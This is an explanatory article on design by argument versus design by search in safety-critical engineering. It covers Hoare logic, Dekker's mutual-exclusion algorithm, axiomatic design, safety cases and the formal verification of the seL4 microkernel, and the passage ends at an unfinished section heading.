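# Design by argument and design by search in safety-critical systems

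## Two ways to arrive at a design, and what a safety case is

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or do other serious harm. Examples include an aircraft's flight controls, a reactor's shutdown system and a driverless car. The people who build such a system have to make it work. They also have to give regulators, operators and the public good reason to believe it will keep working, and they can do these two jobs in either order.

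In *design by argument*, engineers plan an argument that the system is correct and structure the system so that the argument applies to it. In *design by search*, a person or a machine generates candidates, or repeatedly adjusts one candidate, and keeps whatever scores best on some measure. Evolution and neural network training are both searches of this kind. A search can find an excellent design, but the only reason it provides to trust that design is the score. Someone has to build any further argument afterwards, if they can.

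Most real systems mix the two. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), describes the ordinary process, in which engineers state objectives and criteria, consider alternative designs, evaluate them and choose one, usually repeating these steps several times. This is a short search, and the engineers can normally explain why they rejected the other designs.

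### Writing the program to fit the proof

The plainest statement of design by argument comes from programming. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* (1972), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacked the habit of writing a program and then testing it. He wanted programmers to work out what a convincing proof would look like and then write a program that meets the proof's requirements, so that the two "grow hand in hand". Writing the program first and proving it correct afterwards, he argued, would only add to their work. He had already built a multiprogramming system (one that runs several programs at once) this way, as he reported in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1967). Dijkstra stressed that a derivation still takes mathematical invention, and that the proof serves to check the inventions as they come.

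In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) argued against relying on tests, using the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so all of them have to be right. An engineer who treats the circuit as a black box can test only a sample. The alternative is to look inside, which helps only if the circuit has a structure that a person can reason about. Correctness also becomes less likely as the number of parts grows. If each of N parts is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly pᴺ, so a program of 100 parts, each 99% likely to be right, has about a 37% chance of being right throughout.

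Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) described what such a proof consists of. It introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if the assertion P is true before program Q runs, then R is true when Q finishes. Loops are the hard part because they may run any number of times. Hoare's rule for them uses an *invariant*, a condition that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass.

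Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. As long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, because x = x + y × 0, and each pass preserves it, because r falls by y and y × q rises by y. For x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (r, q) goes from (17, 0) to (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q is 17 every time. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y. Together with the invariant, this means that q and r are the quotient and remainder of x divided by y. The proof covers every x and y without any test runs.

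Hoare pointed out that the notation covers only programs that finish. If y is 0, this program keeps subtracting 0 forever, yet the theorem remains true. Dijkstra closed this gap in his Turing lecture with the rule that no programmer should write a loop without an invariant and a proof that the loop ends.

Dijkstra wrongly predicted that methods like these would make large systems virtually free of bugs before the 1970s were over, with a few percent of the usual labour. Hoare had more cautiously expected proofs of substantial programs to stay uncommon until much more powerful proof techniques existed.

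### Independent requirements and the water tap

Mechanical engineers had a similar ambition. Suh (1996), in *Introduction to Axiomatic Design*, blamed many product failures on design by trial and error and wanted, among other things, to reduce "the random search process". Nam Suh, who taught the method at MIT, has the designer begin with a minimal list of *functional requirements*, the things the product has to achieve, and then choose *design parameters*, the physical features that achieve them. His independence axiom is a rule for that choice: keep the functional requirements independent, so that the designer can satisfy each one without disturbing the others. (A second axiom ranks the designs that pass by their probability of success.)

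A matrix records whether a design obeys the rule. With two requirements and two parameters,

FR₁ = A₁₁ DP₁ + A₁₂ DP₂
FR₂ = A₂₁ DP₁ + A₂₂ DP₂

where each A stands for the effect of one parameter on one requirement. The standard teaching example is a water tap. Gunnar Sohlenius devised it in the early 1990s while visiting Suh, according to Foley, Puik and Cochran (2017), in *The Faucet Reloaded*. The user wants to control the flow of the water and its temperature.

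Suppose a tap has one valve for hot water at 60 °C and one for cold at 10 °C, and each is letting through 3 litres a minute. The user gets 6 litres a minute at 35 °C. To reach 40 °C by opening the hot valve, the user has to raise the hot flow to 4.5 litres a minute, which raises the total to 7.5. Each valve changes both the temperature and the total flow. A mixer lever has one motion for the total flow and another for the hot share of it. There may still be two valves behind the lever, but a linkage converts its two motions into the two valve openings.

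In the table, X means that a control affects the requirement, and 0 means that it does not. The left mark in each cell is for the hot valve or for lifting the lever, and the right mark is for the cold valve or for moving the lever sideways.

| | Two valves (coupled) | Imperfect lever (decoupled) | Ideal lever (uncoupled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | X X | X 0 | X 0 |
| Temperature | X X | X X | 0 X |

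Lifting the imperfect lever also shifts the temperature. Its matrix is triangular, and Suh accepts such designs if the user makes the adjustments in the right order, here flow first and then temperature. With two separate valves, no such order exists, so the user turns one, feels the water, turns the other and tries again. *Fundamental Principles Behind Axiomatic Design*, a summary of the method for students, says to avoid coupled designs because they require this repeated adjustment.

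The zeros also let an engineer argue for each requirement separately. To show that the ideal lever gives the right temperature, the engineer only has to consider the sideways motion, and a later change to the lifting mechanism doesn't affect that argument. In a coupled design every argument involves every parameter, so any change means checking all the arguments again. This difference grows quickly with the number of requirements. Suh's example of a drinks can has about 12 functional requirements, such as holding pressure and stacking neatly, and so a matrix of 144 entries. If the matrix is diagonal, 12 short arguments are enough. The can consists of only three pieces of metal, which shows that the axiom doesn't require a separate part for each function, as it is commonly misread to do.

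But each zero is a claim about the world that can be false. Joseph Foley tested the lever tap in his own kitchen in Iceland. With the temperature setting halfway, the water came out at 30.5 °C at low flow, 37.4 °C at medium flow and 41.0 °C at full flow. The split between total flow and the share of hot water depends on similar pressures in the two pipes, but Icelandic hot water arrives at about twice the pressure of the cold. When the dishwasher started, the temperature jumped from 37 °C to almost 51 °C. A thermostatic mixer in Foley's bathroom, which corrects the mix as the temperature drifts, kept the water between 44.4 and 44.8 °C at all three flows.

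The axioms rest on experience. Suh arrived at them by asking what good designs had in common, and regards them as true because there are no counterexamples. A diagonal matrix is therefore weaker support than Hoare's theorem, though it applies to far more things.

### Means and ends

In Suh's scheme, asking "how?" leads from a requirement to a parameter, and asking "why?" leads back. Means-ends design extends that chain over a whole system. The term "means-ends" comes from the study of problem solving, where Newell and Simon (1976) used "means-ends analysis" to mean comparing what one has with what one wants and choosing a step that reduces the difference.

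*Coping with complexity* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1981) applied levels of this kind to industrial plants, whose operators could face hundreds of alarms at once. It described a plant at five levels: its physical form, the physical processes in its components, standard functions such as heat transfer, flows of mass and energy, and, at the top, its purpose. Higher levels explain why a part or function is needed, while lower levels explain its physical capabilities and limits and the causes of faults. For example, a pump is there because the plant needs cooling, and a crack in the pump explains why the cooling has stopped.

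Leveson turned the hierarchy into a format for engineering documents, the intent specification, in which each level supplies the goals for the level below. She acknowledges her debt to Rasmussen in *Rasmussen's legacy*. *Application of a Safety-Driven Design Methodology to an Outer Planet Exploration Mission* (Owens, Herring and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example of a spacecraft that has to land on a planet. The accident to avoid is damage to the craft. The hazard that could lead to it is touching the surface at more than 10 metres per second, so the safety constraint is that the craft must not touch down faster than that. To enforce the constraint, a sensor measures vertical speed during the descent, and the craft switches to a contingency mode if the speed exceeds the limit. An engineer who later wants to replace the sensor can follow the links upward and find out what depends on it.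 The specification records the reasons for the design, so a reviewer can see where to look for a bad one, but it is not a proof.

### Search, scores and training

Newell and Simon say that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible ones. Solving it means repeatedly producing a candidate, scoring it, and deciding what to keep or where to look next. In chess, the final test is simple because anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. But Newell and Simon knew of no generator that produced winning moves directly, so players and programs had to choose between moves using "approximate, and often erroneous, measures" of who was ahead.

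A search can include part of an argument in its generator, the step that produces candidates. For example, one could solve AX + B = CX + D by guessing values of X and testing each. Alternatively, one could allow only operations that leave the solution unchanged, such as subtracting CX from both sides, and pick those that bring the equation closer to the form "X = a number". Every equation produced this way is guaranteed to have the same solution as the original. A designer can similarly restrict a search to candidates that already satisfy some safety condition.

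The training of a neural network is a search too. The network computes outputs from inputs using a large set of numbers, its weights; big models have billions of them. A candidate is one setting w of all the weights. The score is a loss L(w), which measures how far the network's outputs on a batch of examples are from the desired ones. The training program does not try settings at random. It computes the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

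w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here η is the step size. The program then repeats the procedure, often with fresh examples and often many thousands of times. The result is a *trained model*. Its weights have their values because those values lowered the loss, and no engineer chose any of them to satisfy a step in a proof.

The score measures the goal but may not match it exactly. Suppose a computer searched through tap designs and scored each by how close the water came to 41 °C at full flow. Foley's kitchen tap would score perfectly, because he had adjusted it to give exactly that, but it ran more than ten degrees colder at the flow he used for washing his hands. Adding more conditions to the score would catch this fault, but someone has to think of them, and nothing in the search favours good behaviour under conditions the score leaves out.

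### Specifications, trusted bases and safety cases

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. Hoare's P and R together form one, and so does the spacecraft's speed limit. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) instead calls such statements requirements and reserves "specification" for the description of how the system works.

Even a flawless proof depends on things it does not prove. Hoare noted that a correct program gives correct results only if the hardware and the compiler that translates it for the machine are also correct. When a sum exceeds the largest number that a computer can hold, one machine may halt, another may return the largest number and a third may wrap round to zero, so a proof that assumes one of these behaviours does not hold for the other machines. The *trusted base* is everything that has to be right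 for a guarantee to hold: the compiler or proof checker, the model of the hardware, and the specification, which may leave out something that matters.

Proof, testing and statistics support a safety claim in different ways. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. A test shows what happened in the cases tried, so it can reveal a fault but not rule one out. Statistical evidence uses a sample of runs to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate under similar conditions. For example, 3,000 independent runs without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000.

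A *safety case* (or assurance case) brings such material together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument connects claims to the evidence for them. For the spacecraft, the top claim might be that the craft will not touch the surface at more than 10 metres per second. The argument would rest on the sensor and the contingency mode, and the evidence would include calibration records and test descents. A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. For example, if the speed sensor is wrongly calibrated, the craft could come down too fast without entering its contingency mode.

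The phrase "in a given environment" matters because hazards lie in the surroundings. This is why, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself. They see two problems in making a safety case for trained models. First, the developers of a general-purpose model do not know where other people will use it, so they cannot list its hazards. Second, showing that a system meets its specification normally depends on understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible for learned behaviour. One answer is a *guard*, a simpler component that checks the model's behaviour as it runs and for which engineers can give strong assurance.

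Four questions apply equally to a short program from 1959 and a language model from 2026. The first is what the builders claimed, because a claim is often narrower than it sounds, as with Hoare's division program. The second is whether the argument came before or after the design. Engineers who find a gap in their argument early can still change the design, but those who start the argument after the design is finished may only be able to restrict the system's use or add a guard.

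It also matters what the argument assumed, and in aviation accidents the assumptions tend to be what went wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the software-related failures to the requirements themselves or to the assumptions about the world behind them. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor, and the hazard analysis had not dealt properly with that possibility.

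## Dekker's algorithm and Dijkstra's buffer: programs derived from their proofs

The program from 1959 solved a puzzle that Edsger Dijkstra set his colleagues at the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam. Two programs run at the same time and can communicate only by reading and writing shared variables. Each has a *critical section*, a stretch of code that must never run while the other program is in its own critical section. For example, both might use the same printer and jumble their output if they printed at the same time. Computer scientists call this requirement *mutual exclusion*. Dijkstra did not know whether shared variables were enough to guarantee it.

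Forty-two years later, in *What led to "Notes on Structured Programming"* (2001), Dijkstra recalled that he received many solutions, all of them wrong. Refuting them took more and more elaborate counterexamples, so he began requiring that each program come with an argument that it was correct. Within a few hours the mathematician Theodorus Dekker produced a correct program with its argument. According to Dijkstra, Dekker began with the *proof obligations*, the statements that a correctness argument would have to establish. He then chose the form of the argument, and finally wrote the program to fit it.

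Dijkstra warned that he was writing from memory and that his memory had surely been selective. His earlier writings support part of the story. In *About the sequentiality of process descriptions*, from about 1962, he dated Dekker's solution to 1959. In *Cooperating sequential processes* (1965), he mentioned a collection of wrong attempts and people who had begun to doubt that a solution existed. The account of the change of rules and the order in which Dekker worked rests on Dijkstra's 2001 recollection.

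Dijkstra already had a reason to ask for arguments. In 1957 two hardware colleagues proposed that their next machine, the X1, be able to interrupt a running program at any moment. He panicked at the thought of errors he could never reproduce. When he tried to show that the machine could always resume an interrupted program correctly, he found that it could not, and his colleagues had to change the design. The failures he found were so unlikely that tests would probably have missed them.

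### How Dekker's program meets its obligations

In his 1965 lecture notes, Dijkstra refused to assume anything about the speeds of the two programs. Either might pause for any length of time. A solution has to satisfy three requirements:

- **Exclusion:** the programs are never in their critical sections at the same time.
- **Independence:** a program that stops well outside its critical section does not block the other.
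- **Decision:** if both programs want to enter, no combination of speeds can postpone forever the choice of which goes first.

The simplest attempt uses a shared variable, *turn*. Each program enters only when *turn* holds its own number, and sets *turn* to the other program's number when it leaves. The programs then have to alternate, so if one stops for good, the other soon gets stuck.

Other attempts give each program a flag to raise when it wants to enter. If a program first checks that the other's flag is down and then raises its own, both can check before either has raised a flag, and both go in. If each raises its flag first and then checks, both can end up waiting forever. Letting a program lower its flag and try again almost works, but two programs running in step could raise, check and lower their flags together forever. Dijkstra compared this to two people whose telephone call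 is cut off and who both redial and get the engaged signal, although people soon fall out of step and identical machines might not.

| Attempt | Exclusion | Independence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Check, then raise flag | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raise flag, then check | Yes | Yes | No |
| Raise, check, lower and retry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dekker's program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

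Dijkstra added two of the three requirements during the lecture: independence after looking at the turn-only program, and decision after looking at the one that retries. Even in this model example of design by argument, failed candidates helped him work out what he wanted.

Dekker's program uses flags, with *turn* only to settle a tie. Program 1 works as follows, and program 2 is its mirror image:

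1. Raise flag 1.
2. If flag 2 is down, enter the critical section. On leaving, set *turn* to 2, lower flag 1 and carry on with other work.
3. If flag 2 is up and *turn* is 1, keep flag 1 up and go back to step 2.
4. If flag 2 is up and *turn* is 2, lower flag 1, wait until *turn* is 1 and go back to step 1.

Exclusion holds because each program raises its own flag before reading the other's. If both were in their critical sections, whichever raised its flag last would have found the other flag already up, and so could not have entered.

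The decision requirement is met because *turn* changes only when a program leaves its critical section, so it stays the same while both programs are trying to enter. If *turn* is 1, program 2 lowers its flag and waits. Program 1 keeps its flag up and continues checking, so it finds flag 2 down and enters.

Independence looks like the easiest property to prove, because a program that has stopped outside its critical section has its flag down, so the other can enter whatever the value of *turn*. Dijkstra's proof ended there, but Lamport (2021), in *Dijkstra Book Chapter on Concurrent Algorithms*, pointed out that it had missed a case, even though the algorithm was only a few lines long. Program 1 might find flag 2 up, go to step 4 and wait for its turn, while program 2 returned to its other work for good. The algorithm was still correct. Program 1 would not wait forever, because a program that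 has raised its flag must pass through its critical section before returning to other work, and it hands over the turn on the way out.

The proof also assumes that reads and writes are indivisible and take effect in the order written in the program. Many modern processors can perform a read before an earlier write takes effect. On those machines, both programs can read the other's flag as down, and exclusion fails unless the programmer adds special instructions to enforce the order.

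### Deriving the buffer

Dijkstra demonstrated the method in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness*, which he wrote in 1967 and published in 1968. In his example, a *producer* repeatedly makes a portion of information and puts it into a buffer, and a *consumer* repeatedly takes a portion out and uses it. The buffer has unlimited room, so the only possible error is that the consumer tries to take a portion when the buffer is empty.

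To state this precisely, Dijkstra introduced a variable n for the number of portions in the buffer. It starts at 0, every "put" adds 1 and every "take" subtracts 1. The requirement becomes

n ≥ 0

at all times. Only two actions change n, so only they can break the requirement. Putting a portion in is harmless, because if n ≥ 0 then n + 1 ≥ 0. Taking one out is safe only if n is at least 1 beforehand.

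Hoare's P {Q} R notation puts this step in one line. Most writers, including van Emden (2018), in *Correct by construction*, now put the braces around the conditions instead: {p} S {q}, for the condition before, the program and the condition after. This is a *Hoare triple*. For the "take" action it is

{n ≥ 1} n := n − 1 {n ≥ 0}

where := means "becomes". The condition on the left comes from the one on the right: replace n with its new value, n − 1, to get n − 1 ≥ 0, or n ≥ 1. This is the guard that the program needs. The designer has calculated it from the requirement instead of guessing a condition and testing it.

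The consumer could simply keep checking n until it reached 1, but on a computer that several programs share, this wastes processor time. Dijkstra wanted the consumer to sleep until there was something to take. The producer then has to know whether the consumer is ready, so he added a second variable, *hungry*. The consumer sets it to true just before it wants a portion, and the "take" action sets it back to false. A "take" should now happen as soon as

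n ≥ 1 and *hungry*

is true. Only two events can make this condition true: the producer puts in a portion, or the consumer becomes hungry. Dijkstra therefore attached the same check to both. If the condition holds, whichever process has just acted performs the "take" and signals the consumer to go on. The producer may thus take a portion out of the buffer on the consumer's behalf, an arrangement that few programmers would think of first.

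A danger remains if the buffer is empty and the producer puts in a portion just as the consumer becomes hungry. Both could then find the condition true and perform a "take", leaving n at −1. Each event and the check that follows it must therefore form a critical section, which again requires mutual exclusion.

For this Dijkstra used a *semaphore*, a shared variable with the value 0 or 1. A process waits until the semaphore is 1 and sets it to 0 in one indivisible operation. When the process has finished, it sets the semaphore back to 1. A second semaphore, which starts at 0, makes the consumer wait until its portion is ready.

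Dijkstra left out the proof that the two processes can never get stuck waiting for each other, though he thought it was not too difficult. He chose an easy example to keep the paper short.

### Why not prove the finished program?

A reader of the finished buffer program has to read all of it to check that nothing else changes n. Dijkstra already knew that nothing else did, because he had attached each change of n to the action it counts.

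Dijkstra worried more about how much work a proof would take. In *Structured programming* (1969), he considered a program of N "if" statements in a row, each choosing between two actions. A reader who works out the overall effect of each statement needs two steps per statement and N more to follow the sequence, or 3N in total. A reader who traces every route through the program has 2ᴺ routes of N steps each. For 20 statements, the first method takes 60 steps and the second about 21 million. Dijkstra therefore asked which program structures allow proofs of reasonable length, and proposed to write only programs with those structures. By 1971, in a passage that van Emden quotes, he was promising that a programmer who wrote the proof along with the program would spend less effort on both than on programming alone.

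There was little evidence for that promise. Dijkstra admitted in 1969 that he had experimented only with fairly small programs, and van Emden reports that programmers found Hoare's method hard to use in practice. The 1959 contest is also inconclusive, because requiring an argument may have led Dekker to the solution, as Dijkstra believed, or may mainly have discouraged people from handing in wrong ones.

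### The dispute over proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was bound to fail. In their view, mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it, generalise it and use it. Even then they can be wrong for years. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that proofs of programs would never go through this process, because they are too long and dull for anyone to read, and that nobody therefore has good reason to believe them.

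Dijkstra answered the 1977 version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He replied that researchers did exchange and criticise proofs of programs, and that a mathematician's job was to find arguments that avoid needless length. Leslie Lamport, in a letter printed in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), objected that a general election cannot decide whether a theorem is correct. He compared programmers who could only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem on some diagrams.

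An episode from the 1970s supports both sides. Dijkstra, Lamport and three colleagues designed an algorithm that reclaims unused memory while the main program keeps running. Dijkstra's proof convinced all five of them, but it was wrong. M. Woodger, who was not one of the five, found the error, as De Millo and colleagues would expect. But Lamport, who had heard only that there was an error, also found it in about 15 minutes by trying to write a stricter proof, with an invariant that every step had to preserve. Dijkstra had instead reasoned about the possible sequences of events, as he had with Dekker's program.

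De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that requirements start out informal, so no proof can cover the step from what people want to a specification. Dijkstra did not deny this step. His *In reply to comments* called a specification a "logical firewall" between the question of whether a system that meets it is the one we want and the question of whether this system does meet it. Proof can answer only the second. Richard Hill, a developer of statistical software, wrote in another of the 1979 letters that wrong specifications were much the more serious kind of error and often meant extensive rewriting. The aviation accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby reviewed also suggest that wrong specifications are the more serious problem.

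De Millo and colleagues were less accurate about whether proofs could scale. They did not think that proofs of small algorithms could be extended to production software, whose specifications can fill volumes and change daily. The French national railway's payroll, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Engineers have since proved a full operating-system kernel correct, and AI systems now write proofs for finished code, which also weakens Dijkstra's argument that proving a program after writing it takes too much work.

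Their warning about overconfidence has held up better. The designers of the language Euclid made no special provision for handling errors at run time, because they expected every program to be verified. If the specification or the hardware model is wrong, such a program has no special means of handling the resulting errors. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport credited the three with excellent observations, but thought they had attacked a version of verification that only its most naive supporters held. He admitted that there were quite a few of those.

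In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) conceded that most of the disasters that motivated much of the research had not happened. Software errors caused only about ten of the several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, mostly through wrong radiation doses for cancer patients. Hoare credited careful management, testing, debugging and over-engineering. In telephone exchanges, for example, programs that checked the system's records and reset suspicious entries had raised the average time between crashes from hours to months.

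Software could also be reliable while full of errors. Hoare imagined a mature system in which users find 100 new errors a year, each expected to recur only once in 5,000 years. That implies about half a million errors in the code, nearly all of which will never affect anyone, as long as people keep using the software in the same ways. Not all the remedies suit safety-critical systems. A telephone exchange can lose an occasional record without anyone noticing, but Hoare would not recommend tolerating such losses in air traffic control.

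He still thought that research on proof had helped indirectly by leading to better programming languages and clearer program structure. He also recommended formal proof for the most critical parts of large systems, including mutual exclusion, because timing-dependent errors can go undetected in tests for years and then cause a failure costing millions.

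## The seL4 kernel: an operating system shaped for its proof

Hoare recommended proofs for the most critical parts of large systems, and an operating system's kernel is an obvious candidate. The kernel is the part that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. It allocates memory and processor time and keeps programs from interfering with one another. An error in it can corrupt or crash anything on the machine.

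Mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code. At the usual estimate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, they have thousands of bugs, as Heiser (2026) pointed out in *seL4*. A *microkernel* limits the damage these bugs can do by keeping in privileged mode only the code that cannot work outside it. File systems, network software and most device drivers run as ordinary programs.

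A team at the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales built a microkernel called seL4. In July 2009 they finished a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code follows its specification. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote that they knew of no earlier proof of this kind for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The *abstract specification* covers what each operation does but not how. The *executable specification* adds the data structures and algorithms. The C code is the program that people compile and run.

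For the middle level, the kernel developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close enough to mathematics for a tool to translate it into the logic of Isabelle/HOL, the theorem prover that checked the proof. They could also run real programs on the prototype by connecting it to simulated hardware. They then rewrote it by hand in C. This made the kernel faster and avoided relying on Haskell's supporting software, which is much bigger than seL4 and would have needed its own proof.

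The scheduler shows how the levels differ. It decides which *thread* (a sequence of instructions for the processor) runs next. When there is no work to do, an idle thread runs.

| Level | Size | The scheduler at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | Pick any thread that is ready, or the idle thread |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, from 5,700 of Haskell | Search the queues from the highest priority down and run the first ready thread |
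| C code | 8,700 lines of C | Do the same with arrays, pointers and linked lists |

*Refinement* means that a detailed system has been proved to do only what a more abstract description allows. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. Any property of the abstract specification that can be written as a Hoare triple therefore also holds for the C code, and an engineer can establish it by studying the abstract specification, which is shorter and simpler.

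A kernel can run for years and in countless different ways, so nobody can compare the levels run by run. *Forward simulation* reduces the task to single steps. The prover needs a relation R that links each state s of the detailed system to the abstract states σ that it can represent. The proof obligation for each kind of step is:

if R(σ, s) holds and the detailed system can go from s to s′, then the abstract system can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

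It follows that if the two systems start in states related by R, every run of the detailed system, however long, matches a run that the abstract specification allows. R plays the same role as the invariant in Hoare's division program.

Suppose threads A and B are ready, A has the higher priority, and a third thread, C, has the highest priority but is waiting for a message. The abstract scheduler may pick A, B or the idle thread. The executable scheduler starts with the highest-priority queue. If C is still in that queue, the scheduler removes it because C is not ready, then keeps searching until it finds A. The abstract scheduler could also have picked A, so the step has a match. Removing C needs no match, because the abstract scheduler has no queues and depends only on which threads are ready.

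The C code has to keep those queues up to date. When a queued thread changes priority, for example, a function has to remove it from its old queue and, if it is ready, add it to the new one. If the code had left the thread in the old queue, the C scheduler could later have made a choice that the executable specification forbids, and the proof would have failed.

The proof assumes almost nothing about the programs that run on the kernel. It models them as making arbitrary changes to any memory they can access, so it covers faulty and malicious programs as well as correct ones.

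### Choosing a structure that a proof can handle

Much of seL4's design came from L4, an existing family of microkernels, so the team did not derive the kernel from its proof the way Dijkstra derived his buffer. But the team knew it would have to prove Hoare triples function by function, and it chose structures that would keep those proofs manageable. About 80% of the properties in the proof concern preserving invariants, so the structures that make the proof hardest are those in which many pieces of code can change the same data.

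Concurrency is the clearest example of how the proof shaped seL4's design. Suppose a kernel operation consists of step A followed by step B, and other code can run in between. Step A must then leave the kernel in a state that suits any code that might run next, and all of that code must preserve whatever B relies on. Dekker had to deal with this for two short programs, but in a kernel it could involve almost every operation. seL4 mostly avoids the problem by finishing each program's request before starting the next, so most operations can be verified as a single uninterrupted sequence.

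Interrupts, which had alarmed Dijkstra in 1957, reintroduce the problem. Switching them off whenever the kernel runs would make the proof easy, but an urgent signal from a device might wait too long. seL4 keeps them off most of the time and checks for waiting interrupts at a few chosen points. If it finds one, it leaves the current operation, returns to the boundary between the kernel and ordinary programs, and handles the interrupt as a new event. It then restarts the original operation, re-establishing all its preconditions. The team therefore did not have to prove that interrupt handlers preserve the special conditions that hold partway through an operation.

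Only deleting kernel objects needs these checks, because cleaning up after an object can take any length of time. The kernel records how far it has got, so a restarted deletion continues from there.

Other choices removed or simplified other obligations:

| Design choice | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|
| Device drivers run as ordinary programs, apart from a timer driver | The kernel proof does not have to cover their code |
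| Programs outside the kernel decide how to divide up memory | The team had to prove that the kernel allocates memory correctly, but not that the division is sensible |
| Most system calls finish all their checks before they change anything | No need to show that the kernel can undo a half-finished call |
| The kernel's own memory has a fixed place in every program's address space | No memory faults to deal with while the kernel runs |
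| The C code never takes the address of a local variable | No need to show that writing through a pointer leaves local variables alone |

The programmers also gave up "goto" statements and calls through function pointers. C does not fix the order of evaluation within an expression, so wherever an expression contained several function calls, Isabelle had to prove that the calls had no side effects. For data packed into individual bits, the team wrote a tool that generates both the C code and a proof that the code is correct.

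These restrictions slowed the kernel only slightly. The speed of messages between programs matters most in a microkernel, because nearly everything depends on them. seL4 could send a message in 224 processor cycles, while a comparable L4 kernel took 206 with hand-written assembly code and 756 with ordinary C. seL4's fast C code for sending messages was not yet part of the proof in 2009, but *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team later verified it. When researchers at UCLA tried to verify a kernel in the 1970s, the simplifications they needed made it about ten times slower.

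Designing for proof may have saved effort. The design, the Haskell prototype and the C code took 2.2 person-years, while another team had needed about six to develop a similar kernel called Pistachio. The comparison is only suggestive because the teams and kernels were different.

### What the proof cost and what it found

The proof took about 20 person-years, with around nine spent on general tools and libraries and 11 on work specific to seL4. It is about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or more than 20 for every line of C. Nobody has to read it, because Isabelle checks every step and can export proofs for a small separate program to check again. This answers the objection from De Millo and colleagues that nobody would read proofs like this.

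Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take about six person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, reports that AI has since greatly reduced the work proofs require.

Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants. Some are simple, such as the rule that only the idle thread is ever in the idle state. Others together justify a faster way to check that memory is safe to reuse. Before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to the objects in that block. A program can use an object only through a *capability*, a token that records the program's rights to the object, and the kernel tracks which capabilities derive from which. So instead of searching all of memory, which would be slow, the kernel can check a single pointer to see whether any capability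 derives from the one for the block.

The argument that this is enough goes as follows:

1. Any object that contains references to other objects has a capability somewhere.
2. Any capability for an object in the block derives from the block's own capability.
3. If object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x, directly or indirectly.

If no capability derives from the block's capability, then by (2) the objects in the block have no capabilities, so by (1) they contain no references. Nothing can refer to them either, because by (3) they would then contain a reference back to it. The kernel can therefore safely reuse the memory. The shortcut requires every other kernel operation to preserve all three invariants.

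The first part of the proof, from the abstract to the executable specification, took about eight person-years and led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of the changes related to bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on input from programs. The rest made the proof easier. Because the designers were still working on the kernel, they and the proof team could discuss each change and its likely effect on speed.

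By the time the second part began, students had used the kernel in several projects and developers were moving it to another type of processor. This work had uncovered 16 defects in the C code. Verification found another 144, mostly typing errors, misreadings of the specification and failures to update the code after the specification changed. For example, the interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code tested for 0. Many of the errors could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. These figures do not show how proof compares with thorough testing, because nobody had systematically tested the C code first. But verification also found simple typing errors in the executable specification, which the developers had tested fairly well.

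The work needed to verify a later change varies widely. One new system call, which combined a few existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Adding *reply capabilities*, which let a program answer a message once and are then deleted, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year of new proof work, or 17% of the original effort. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, but now it did so while sending messages. This broke several invariants, which the team had to revise and prove for the whole kernel.

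Heiser reports that verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. Dividing a system into independent modules would help, but a minimal kernel is what Suh calls a coupled design, with functions that depend heavily on one another. This is a strong reason to keep the kernel small by moving as much as possible out of it.

### What the proof assumed

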